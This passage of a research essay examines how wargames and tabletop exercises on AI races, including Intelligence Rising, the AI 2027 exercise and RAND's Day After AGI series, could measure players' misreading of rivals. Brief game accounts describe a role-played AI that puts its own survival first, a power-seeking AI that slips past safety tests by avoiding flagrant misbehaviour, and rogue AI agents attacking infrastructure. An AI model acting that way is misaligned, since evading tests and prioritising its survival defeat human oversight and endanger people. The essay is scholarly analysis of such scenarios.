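The 24 correct accusations are justified distrust, the 21 wrong ones are false alarms, and the 6 hostile moves the player did not suspect are misses. The player was right 73 times, barely more than the 70 for someone who never suspected anything.

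The hit rate is 24 out of 30, or 80 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 21 out of 70, or 30 percent. Both rates are needed because a player who called every move hostile would have a hit rate of 100 percent, but also a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two. It assumes that every move gives the player an impression of how threatening it is. Impressions of harmless moves follow a bell curve, and impressions of hostile moves follow a bell curve of the same width centred higher on the scale. The curves overlap, so the player has to pick a cutoff and call everything above it hostile.

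The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). It reflects how well the player can tell hostile moves from harmless ones, and it is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, *c*, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative criterion means the player leans towards calling moves hostile.

To calculate them, the researcher converts each rate to a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For 80 percent, *z* is 0.842, and for 30 percent it is −0.524.

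- *d′* = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37
- *c* = −(0.842 + (−0.524)) / 2 ≈ −0.16

The player can tell the two kinds of move apart fairly well and leans slightly towards suspicion.

A second player with the same *d′* but a criterion of 0.5 would correctly identify about 17 of the 30 hostile moves and wrongly accuse the rival about 8 times. She would be right 79 times out of 100, six more than the first player. She is no better at reading the rival, but she scores higher because she trusts more and most of the moves are harmless. She would also miss 13 hostile moves, compared with 6 for the first player.

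Jervis's argument about the harm done by the two errors applies here too. With 30 hostile moves in 100 and a *d′* of 1.37, the first player's criterion is best if a miss does about three times as much harm as a false alarm. If the two do equal harm, the best criterion is about 0.62, and the first player is much too suspicious.

The Brier score also takes into account how sure the player was, which these calls leave out. If "hostile" meant 100 percent and "harmless" meant 0, the first player's 27 wrong calls would give her a score of 0.27. That is worse than the 0.21 she would get by ignoring the moves and answering 30 percent every time. But the moves she called hostile were hostile 53 percent of the time, and those she called harmless were hostile 11 percent of the time. If she had given those figures as her probabilities, she would have scored about 0.17, so her impressions of the rival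 were useful as long as she didn't treat them as certain.

### What each side thinks the other expects

The questions so far have been about first-order beliefs, meaning what Birch thinks Alder intends. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief, such as what Alder thinks Birch thinks Alder intends. To measure it, the researcher asks Alder's team to guess which probability Birch's team has just written down.

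Suppose Alder's team plans to finish its safety tests. Birch's team puts the chance that Alder will race at 60 percent, and Alder's team guesses that Birch's figure is 10 percent. Birch's Brier score is 0.36, and the squared error of Alder's guess is (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25. Alder's team has made the mistake Jervis described of assuming that its peaceful intentions are obvious.

Second-order questions also help explain why a team races. A team might think its rival is peaceful but race anyway because it fears the rival doesn't trust it. A researcher who asked only about first-order beliefs might wrongly attribute the racing to greed.

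### When nobody recorded the beliefs

Most games don't follow this procedure, and their researchers have to work with weaker evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debriefs | How players explain their choices, and what surprised them | Players know how the game ended |
| Questionnaires | What players expected, if they answered before the move | Broad questions give answers that nobody can score |
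| Coded transcripts | What a team said about its rival while deciding | Players leave things unsaid, and coders have to interpret the rest |
| Facilitators' recollections | Deceptions and misunderstandings visible only to someone who saw both sides | Striking episodes are easier to remember than dull ones |
| Escalation alone | That the players' choices led to conflict | Several different beliefs could have led there |

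Transcripts are probably the best of these. If Alder plans to finish the tests while Birch is convinced that Alder is sprinting, transcripts of their private discussions can show that the misreading existed before the move. Two people should code the transcripts separately, without knowing how the game ended, so that the researcher can check whether they agree. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising knew both sides' secrets, but their reports rely largely on memory.

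Escalation is not reliable evidence of what a team believes about its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, a team will race even if it trusts its rival completely, and real players don't reliably act on their beliefs. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2004) compared players' predictions with their moves. In almost half of the games, players failed to choose the best move given their own prediction.

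In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people recruited online, 340 of whom completed the study. Each played a company developing a technology, with a prize for whoever got further. Every round, players chose between safe development, for one step forward, and unsafe development, for one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did, but they raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything.

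Changing the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled after the opponent chose it in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test this, and the effect was weaker in their preregistered statistical model.

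The researchers attribute the pattern to competitive pressure and the fear of falling behind. It would also fit players who were retaliating, or who had come to expect more unsafe choices and overestimated how many their competitor would make. The researchers didn't ask for predictions during the race. In a survey afterwards, players could say in their own words whether they had expected their competitor to choose safe or unsafe development more often, but by then they had seen every choice the competitor made. No AI-race experiment seems to have come closer to measuring what players believe about a rival.

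### Making players misread each other

Players in a simple, open game may read each other's intentions accurately, which leaves little misreading to study. Experimenters therefore add features that are easy to misread.

An ambiguous incident is one that fits more than one intention. To create one, the researcher could tell some Alder teams to value safety and others to value speed, and give all of them a reason to buy chips and stop publishing. Birch's teams would see the same signs in both cases, so they could tell the two kinds of team apart only by other clues, such as how Alder negotiates.

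When moves are hidden, players have to guess at them from results. A wrong guess also does more harm, since a rival can get a long way ahead before anyone notices.

When messages are noisy, what one side sends sometimes differs from what the other receives. A researcher who controls the noise can calculate what a perfectly reasonable player would believe. Suppose Alder's teams race 20 percent of the time, every race shows up as a race, and a fault makes 10 percent of restrained moves look like races too. Out of 100 moves, Birch's team will see 20 real races and 8 false ones. A team that sees a race should therefore put the chance that it is real at 20/28, or 71 percent. A team that says 98 percent has overread the evidence, whereas one that says 71 percent and turns out to be wrong was unlucky. The researcher can therefore measure Jervis's distinction between outcome and process, which few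 historical cases allow.

Accidents work in a similar way, except that the rival can't tell that they are accidents. The facilitator might rule that one of Alder's AI agents has accessed Birch's servers by mistake. Birch's team learns only that there was an intrusion, while Alder's written plan shows the researcher that nobody ordered it. The researcher can then see whether Birch blames the director, and whether an explanation from Alder changes Birch's judgment.

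The last method is to give players different briefings about the same rival. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) uses an auction in which both players pay their final bid but only the higher bidder wins, so it is easy to keep bidding for too long. The experimenters varied what people were told about their opponent independently of whom they faced, so they can tell how much of the escalation comes from the label. For example, they told 170 people that the opponent was "human or AI." Of these, 52 faced a person, 60 faced an AI trained to imitate people, and 58 faced an AI trained to play as well as possible against them. An AI-race game could use this method by telling only half of the Birch teams that Alder once broke an agreement.

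An assigned role can change how people read a briefing. Babcock and colleagues told half their participants that they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute and half that they would represent the defendant, then gave everyone identical material about the case. The two groups read it in self-serving ways and disagreed about what a fair judgement would be.

Methods like these can show what causes misreading but not how common it is, because the experimenter determines how many chances there are for a false alarm, for example by putting an unexplained accident into every game.

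### What can distort the results

Asking people what they expect may change what they do. A team that has to put a number on Alder's hostility may think harder about Alder than it otherwise would. Rutstrom and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, tested this in a repeated two-player game and found that paying for predictions changed play, but only in early rounds and only among players with strongly lopsided payoffs. Asking without payment had no such effect. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects, and Schotter and Trevino (2014) conclude in their survey, *Belief Elicitation in the Laboratory*, that asking is not too intrusive.

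These results are reassuring, but they come from short, abstract games. A crisis exercise may have only five or six turns, so the early rounds would make up most of it. The easiest safeguard is to run some games without the questions and see whether they go differently.

Paying players for accurate predictions can distort the beliefs they report. In the assurance game between Alder and Birch, Birch's managers get nothing if they hold back and Alder races. If they also earn money for accurate predictions, they can insure themselves by holding back while predicting that Alder will race. Their stated beliefs would then be more suspicious than their real ones. *S Equilibrium* (2023) avoided this by choosing at random, each round, whether to pay a player for the game or for the prediction.

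Even with random payment, if a question depends on what a person chose, the person may change the choice to make the question easier, as Pęski and Stewart point out. Someone taking a multiple-choice test could pick an obviously wrong answer, then earn a reward for being sure it was wrong. Birch's team might likewise provoke Alder, because a provoked rival is easier to predict.

The rules of a game can also reward suspicion. If racing carries no penalty until the last turn, a team loses little by assuming the worst about its rivals. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, played by language models. The states avoided war in the first version and in the second, where Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms,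 and the game turned nuclear. Someone who saw only the third version might have concluded that the players had misread each other, but Red was following its instructions. League and Dawson also think that wargames push players towards action in a way that real life does not.

Facilitators can have the same effect. In *Article Review 157* (2022), Tecott warns that the people who decide the results of moves often work in a hurry and out of sight, and have their own teaching or research goals. They sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want. A facilitator who wants officials to leave worried about escalation may introduce many unexplained accidents.

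Players also bring their own country's thinking to a foreign role. If American graduates play both the American and the Chinese governments, the American team may predict the Chinese team very well because both teams went to the same universities and read the same articles. Their accuracy would be weak evidence of how well American officials understand Beijing. Players can also act out a caricature of a ruthless foreign power, in which case the other team is right to distrust them within the game. Tecott counts the difficulty of representing an adversary's thinking among the main obstacles to applying wargame results to the real world.

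The number of independent cases is usually small. Even if all 100 moves in the worked example were independent, the 95 percent range for the criterion would run from about −0.46 to 0.14, so the player might have no lean towards suspicion. Moves within one game aren't independent either, because a betrayal on the second turn affects every move after it. If the 100 moves came from five games of twenty moves each, with a modest correlation of 0.2 between moves in the same game, they would provide about as much information as 21 independent moves. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the objective or something else caused the escalation.

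Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, still see wargames as a good way to study rare events that leave little evidence. By Tecott's account, they argue that wargames absorb players more than surveys do, can use people who resemble real decision-makers, and make players live with the consequences of their choices. They accept that the features that make a game absorbing also make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor. They recommend using games to explain events rather than predict them. Tecott finds this too modest, since knowing what causes a behaviour should help predict it. She also doubts that anyone can reproduce the stress of a decision that could kill millions.

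### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played how rival generators would behave in a new market. The result was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it, but it turned out to be accurate. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes this case, then tests whether role-play is usually that accurate.

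Green used six real disputes whose outcomes were known, and disguised some of them. Participants read a description of a dispute and a list of possible decisions, and had to identify the one the parties had made. One group used its own judgement, and a second consisted of 21 game theorists. In a third, people took on the parties' roles, argued the matter out, and recorded what they decided. Four of the disputes, and most of the data on them, came from earlier work by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who modelled AI races).

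| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution deal between companies | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's policy on a harmful drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
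| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Role-play did best in every dispute except the one about the drug company, where all the role-players played members of the company's board and nobody played the consumers. Without that case, game theorists average 28 percent, no better than chance, and role-players average 61 percent. The advantage of role-play seems greatest when people have someone to argue with.

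Armstrong's commentary on the study, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that its design favoured the game theorists. He thought their lead over unaided judgement might be an illusion, and that role-play's advantage was probably larger than Green had found. Armstrong was not an independent critic, but Green's next study supported his doubt about the game theorists' lead. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) covered eight disputes. Game theorists were right 31 percent of the time, students using their own judgement 32 percent, and role-players 62 percent. Five of the eight disputes came from earlier research, so the study is only partly a new test.

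There are other reasons for caution. Green contacted 558 people to get his 21 game theorists, who spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. The first study's 158 role-play forecasts cover only six disputes, and another six might have given a different average. The role-players also chose from a short list of outcomes, which people in a real crisis don't have.

None of the six disputes was an international crisis. Most were about pay or business, between parties who had dealt with each other for years and would have to keep doing so. Rival states building a new technology in secret know far less about each other. Green also scored only the final decision, so a group could match the nurses' real settlement even if the two sides had misread each other throughout.

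## Role-play games with AI developers and governments

In Intelligence Rising, people play both the developers and the governments, so every team can misread the intentions of human rivals. From early on, the designers wanted the game to explore, among other questions, how actors respond when they suspect others of pursuing advanced research in secret (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*). They had already run about 30 games, but most were free-form and went in so many directions that patterns were hard to find. A structured version with fixed teams gave them a better chance of finding some.

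### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The first structured version had eight players. Two played China's president and defence minister, two played their American counterparts, and the other four played the chief executives and AI lab heads of Tencent and Alphabet. In later games, teams usually had two or three people, and Microsoft or Baidu sometimes replaced one of the companies. Each turn covers about two years, and the teams negotiate before committing to their moves.

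Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries open the way to others. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. Each discovery unlocks products and capabilities that raise a team's scores for budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military) and cyber power. For example, a text-completion product adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds to soft power. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build radically transformative AI, either as AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or as a broad collection of AI services.

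According to the player slides for an early online version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team can win by safely developing one of the two transformative systems, or by holding a three-point lead over everyone else in one of its powers for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative system without enough safety work.

A final dice roll decides whether a transformative system is safe. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending for everyone. If two systems each have a 70 percent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 49 percent. A careful team therefore has good reason to worry about what a careless rival intends to do.

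### A secret project in one turn

Suppose that in the third turn Alphabet's team puts three units of research talent into a safety project. Publishing the work would reveal how Alphabet's best model operates, so the team keeps the allocation secret. Under the rules in the slides, at least one of a team's two policy actions must be public, so Alphabet announces a hiring drive and secretly strengthens its cyber defences.

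The Chinese government's team hears about the hiring drive but sees no new research. The laboratory may be secretly sprinting towards AGI, or it may just have had bad luck. Each unit of talent gives one roll of a six-sided die, and a five or six is a success. If one success is enough, a laboratory using three units will still fail about 30 percent of the time.

The Chinese team can use a secret action to hack Alphabet and find out what its project is. If the hack fails, the team has to choose its next move without knowing. Because both teams commit to their moves before learning the other's, Alphabet's players might publish their safety results on the following turn to calm everyone down while the Chinese players attack Alphabet's servers.

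The Chinese players may have had a reason to attack besides misreading Alphabet's intentions, although the facilitator, who knows that Alphabet was working on safety, might remember the attack as a response to a false alarm. If the defensive work raised Alphabet's cyber power from 5 to 6 and no other team has more than 4, one more point would put Alphabet three ahead, and it would win by staying there for a turn. Even a team that fully understood Alphabet's motives would want to prevent that. The scoring creates a security dilemma because points gained for defence count towards victory.

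Alphabet's secret allocation records what the company was doing, but the published rules don't require anyone to record what the Chinese team believed.

### What the facilitators remember

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had all helped design the game, ran them, sometimes together. In the 17 report forms, they rated the prominence of themes such as espionage, military threats and agreements. Alexander Saeri, the only author who wasn't a facilitator, gave each of the three his own forms to reread. Each then listed the patterns he remembered, and the three sorted their lists into clusters. The study therefore uses phrases such as "most games" or "quite a few games" and rarely gives a count.

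In one of these patterns, teams behaved properly in public and cheated in private. Talk about safety was also hard to interpret. In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could reflect either the players' own convictions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. They saw the secret moves and still leave both explanations open, so a rival team would probably have had trouble choosing between them.

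Even when companies made all their research public, they almost always ended up racing. They could see what their competitors were working on, so misreading a hidden project can't explain why they raced, although they may still have misjudged what the others planned to do next.

The teams also tended to form national blocs, but the American government's players spent the early turns persuading companies to join them, and companies often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. Towards the end of a game, the government and a company often formed a partnership in which the company kept the final say over deployment and the state provided military protection. A Chinese team that assumed the government controlled such a partnership would have been wrong about who decided on deployment.

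Public disagreements between a company and its government could also mislead rivals. American companies often objected to developing autonomous weapons, but in many games they did the research secretly as part of a bargain with their government. A foreign team that believed the public refusal would have missed this research.

Governments often responded slowly to what companies were doing. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued large-scale automation of jobs or radically transformative AI. These players may have misread the companies' plans, or known about them but not known how to regulate them.

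In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, China and Tencent know what Alphabet is building, from its published research or from spying, and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the work or steal it. The attackers are right about the project but could still be wrong about what the United States would do with the technology. Play usually stops soon after deployment, so nobody finds out except through the facilitator's closing story.

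Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a runner-up would probably feel justified in attacking, because a rival's deployment could look like a threat to its existence. They now consider a prior agreement protecting each side's autonomy critical when one system is likely to dominate. Such an agreement would help only if the runner-up trusted it, and they admit it's unclear what would stop the winner from breaking it.

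Theft is the clearest sign of misreading in the study. In many games, players stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or algorithmic secrets. The victims were often surprised near the end, when they learned that several turns of work might have been wasted. This suggests that they failed to anticipate the theft, although the facilitators inferred the surprise from watching, and some victims may have expected spies but neglected their defences.

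### One game from several sides

The players of one early online game later published their recollections. These anecdotes were written with hindsight, but they describe what each player was secretly planning, which a facilitator's summary usually can't.

The person playing China had played before and expected the others to be kind people who wanted a safe ending. This player planned to negotiate warmly while secretly building up cyber power. The two American players spent several turns arranging a treaty to stop most advanced AI research, and discovered late that China was close to winning through cyber power.

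The American government then told Alphabet's player that it would ignore a breach of the treaty if Alphabet was developing cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went for AGI instead, reasoning that if someone was going to build it, it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research. The government had misjudged its own country's developer and had no actions left that turn to stop it.

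Alphabet's player made a mistake too. The research was supposed to be secret, but the player announced it openly because they hadn't understood how secret moves worked. China responded with military strikes and a cyberattack. The speed and force of the response shocked Alphabet's player, since other companies had done advanced research without being punished.

Alphabet really was pursuing AGI in breach of the treaty, so China did not attack over a false alarm. The facilitator had the rest of the world turn against the United States, although its players had agreed to something narrower. This is a little like the dispute over Samoa, except that here the American government was only partly innocent.

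In all three errors, a player expected a rival to be milder or more cooperative than it was. Jervis described the opposite tendency, but these players had met through a programme for people interested in AI safety, and at least one had counted on the others being trusting. The China player's prediction was good, but it was about the people in the game and had little to do with how the American government behaves.

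### How far the rules produced the deception

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, though strictly speaking it isn't, because all the teams can lose together. But the slides describe no way for them to win together. One of the American players in the treaty game recalled caring more about avoiding disaster than about who won, but feeling that acting that way would spoil a competitive game. The player wanted a version with a victory that everyone could share.

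The length of the game also matters. Players learn from the slides to expect four to six rounds, so they know roughly when cheating will stop having consequences. Formal models of repeated play predict that restraint will fail in those conditions, and many of the attacks and broken agreements did come near the end. By contrast, a real company that cheats on a treaty has to deal with the same officials the following year.

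Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, players often defected. The facilitator privately asked players whether they would comply, which may have encouraged some defections by presenting cheating as one of two standard options to players who might not have thought of it. The facilitator also indicated how easy defection would be, based on how much effort the teams had put into verification.

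Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the defector was usually a team with a lot of research capacity. Most of these games had at least one defector, but this could happen even if most teams were honest. If each of four teams had an independent 30 percent chance of defecting, at least one would defect in 76 percent of games. A player would then usually be right to believe that somebody was cheating, but would be wrong 70 percent of the time when accusing a particular rival. The study doesn't include how often each team defected, so we can't tell how much of the distrust between any two teams was justified.

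The facilitator could have tested whether teams misread each other by asking each of the four to predict whether each of the others would comply with an agreement. This would give twelve predictions per game, along with the true answers. Agreements were rare, so it would take many games to collect a useful number, but the question would be easy to add because the facilitator already talks to the teams privately.

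The final decision to deploy is more clear-cut. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a good deal about AI safety and had spent the game discussing it. A prediction that rivals would deploy as soon as possible would therefore have been right every time the choice came up.

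Real developers would not necessarily do the same. In the game, a team that waited might give up its chance of winning, and after several hours of play people probably want to roll the dice. Teams did sometimes agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached a transformative system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these pauses often led to better outcomes, although they thought them perhaps less realistic.

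### Who was playing China

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 6 in continental Europe and 1 in Singapore, and 8 were fully remote. None took place in China. All five conference games were at events of the Effective Altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Most of the other groups heard about the game by word of mouth. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

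The portrayal of China in these games is hard to interpret. In the facilitators' experience, players acting as the Chinese government tended to put safety first and behaved more predictably than the American side. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't claim that the real Chinese government would do the same. Players from the United States and Europe were more comfortable in Western roles, but the facilitators doubt that they played those roles more accurately as a result. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one. British students worried about AI might well play China as cautious, and the American team would then be right to trust China, but for reasons that wouldn't apply outside the game.

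The facilitators' views could also affect the results, because they had to decide on the spot whether a hack worked or how Congress would react to a nationalisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators steered the stories, both openly and without meaning to. The facilitators also regularly compared notes, so three people's memories of the same pattern are not independent observations. The game was meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 (*Seeing the future of AI*) that he hoped it would help the Trump administration see the need for coordination on AI development. A facilitator who hopes players will learn this may be more likely to notice and remember games in which rivalry ended badly.

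Gruetzemacher and colleagues still think the game is informative, because so few companies and governments have much control over advanced AI that four teams can produce a fairly plausible story. In the early free-form games, adding weaker actors rarely changed the outcome. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge. The designers also made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to surprise people, and were dismayed when actual progress was closer to the game than to their forecasts.

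Avin and colleagues argue more generally that role-play suits problems in which outcomes depend on several parties' decisions and nobody can list all the options in advance. They say it can reveal possibilities that a lone forecaster would dismiss. They also cite later work by Green and Armstrong in which people who only imagined themselves in the parties' positions forecast badly.

These are good reasons to take the game's scenarios seriously, but they are less helpful on misreading, because a game can get the pace of technology right even if its players trust each other far more or far less than real officials do. The designers suggest that other teams build their own games so that researchers can compare the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mentioned a separate study, using surveys and interviews, of how the game affects its players. That would be useful, but it would address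 a different question from whether players judge their rivals correctly.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that speeds up its own development becomes superhuman within a few years. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run a tabletop exercise based on the scenario more than 30 times, for 8 to 14 people at a time. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

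The event page for one session, Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, lists roles for the American government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The company's leadership and safety team are separate roles, so people inside one developer can misread each other. This is less likely in Intelligence Rising, where each company's team makes decisions together. The facilitator, known as "Reality," plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn covers one to three months, compared with about two years in Intelligence Rising.

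Play begins at April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The American players therefore have grounds to distrust China before anyone has made a move. But the theft was written into the scenario, so it is not evidence of how the person playing China will behave, and the American players may distrust someone who intends to cooperate.

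The AI Futures Project describes the outcomes only briefly. Most games end with superintelligence, there are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a world war. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Officials in those games may have misread the company's ambitions, or understood them and done nothing. The project doesn't report what any team believed about another. The outcomes also aren't independent evidence for the scenario in *AI 2027*, since more than a dozen of these exercises helped shape it.

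Participants have published a few accounts of their own. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, who played the AI, describes rolling dice at the start to determine its values. The dice produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

This procedure settles a player's intentions before play begins, which is unusual in games like these. Each turn, the facilitator could ask the company's players what they think the AI wants and check their answers against the dice. This would measure how well developers read their own AI, but not how well they read a rival company.

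Another participant recalls an error of this kind from one game. The company's safety tests failed to catch an AI that was seeking power, because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided.

The same account describes a failure to cooperate that can be explained without any misreading. In that game, China's leaders were competent and very afraid of AI, and they wanted a treaty to pause development but couldn't get one. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and China had nothing to offer a leading rival that didn't share its fear. The American players would have had the same reason to refuse even if they had believed everything the Chinese said. The participant recalled that in an earlier game, with a cautious and capable American government, China had been willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future.

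### Other games with developers

Several newer games include AI developers as players, but they were designed to study other questions. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the AI Futures exercise for animal advocates, with roles for governments, leading AI laboratories, meat companies, funders and the media. Its organisers wanted to know whether the advocates' strategies would survive rapid AI progress. In Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, eight players act as leaders in American AI companies, politics and defence under a president who has promised to fire every federal worker. If someone recorded what the players expected, a game like this could show companies and officials within one country misjudging each other.

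Reliance on facilitators' judgment also limits these games. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, who had played both that game and the AI Futures exercise, wished that responses to players' creative strategies were more accurate and depended less on the facilitator's quick decisions. Players have to guess what the facilitator will allow as well as what their rivals intend, so a player who seems to have misread a rival may instead have misread the facilitator.

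No published evaluation of Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures exercise seems to have compared players' beliefs with their rivals' plans. Both games do have people playing the rivals, whereas in RAND's *Infinite Potential* players advise an American president about a Chinese AGI programme that exists only in the scenario.

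## Exercises and games about US-China rivalry

RAND runs its Day After AGI exercises on the Infinite Potential platform, and every participant plays an American. Girven, describing the series for the team behind it, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so groups averaged 13 or 14 people. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports a total of hundreds of simulations.

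### How a Day After exercise runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation, act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Whoever plays the Treasury secretary, for example, should look after the Treasury's interests but needn't imitate any real secretary. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today.

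In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, they get an update, usually that the crisis has worsened, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendation.

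RAND's designers write the scenario in advance, so China does the same thing whether the players threaten it or offer it a treaty. The exercises therefore can't produce the kind of spiral Jervis described.

RAND designed these exercises to learn which questions officials would have to answer in a crisis and which tools and plans they would wish they had. The notetakers concentrated on those points. RAND did not design the exercises to test how well officials judge China's intentions.

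### Two Moonshots

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support. Its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs of the scenario. Players had to decide how much to believe the technical claims in both briefings. China's schedule implied that AGI was about a year away, and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself.

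Players also disagreed about first-mover advantage, a benefit that goes to whoever gets AGI first and that latecomers can't easily erase. Their views affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China harder to control.

How long players thought they had to respond also depended on what they took AGI to be. Someone who pictures a very good office assistant might expect its effects to take years to appear, while someone who pictures a system that improves itself might expect them within weeks. Players who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them could make a misreading of China harder to correct, because those procedures give other agencies a chance to object.

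The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country with AGI would still need to find valuable tasks for it and carry them out more cheaply than by other means, which might sometimes be unworkable. If CNAS is right, players who were sure of a first-mover advantage may have been willing to accept a more dangerous relationship with China for a smaller gain than they expected. They could make this mistake about technology and power even if they read China's intentions correctly.

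The players also differed on safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or slowing China's, while those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

The second group did not necessarily trust China more. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the level of trust needed for restraint is the gain from racing alone divided by the shared loss from the danger. Suppose two players both think there is a 50 percent chance that China will hold back, and both put the gain at 4. One puts the shared loss at 6, so she needs a 67 percent chance and recommends racing. The other puts it at 12, so he needs only a 33 percent chance and recommends a deal.

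Players' policy preferences could also have shaped their beliefs. A player who already wanted to compete with China may have found it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could test whether beliefs affect advice by telling half the groups that an AGI lead would be permanent and the other half that rivals could copy the technology within months.

Many measures players favoured, such as capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to classified data for AI companies, would look to Beijing like an American push to speed up AI development. A real Chinese government might speed up in response, but nobody in the exercise was there to respond on China's behalf.

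### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with groups of 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Everyone in the last group was a current or former government official. The other three groups had six officials among their 39 players, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The briefing doesn't identify the attacker. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

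All four groups discussed who was responsible, and the answer determined what they wanted to do about China.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

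The players thought the United States could not both rush forces towards Taiwan and ask Beijing for close cooperation on network security. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action.

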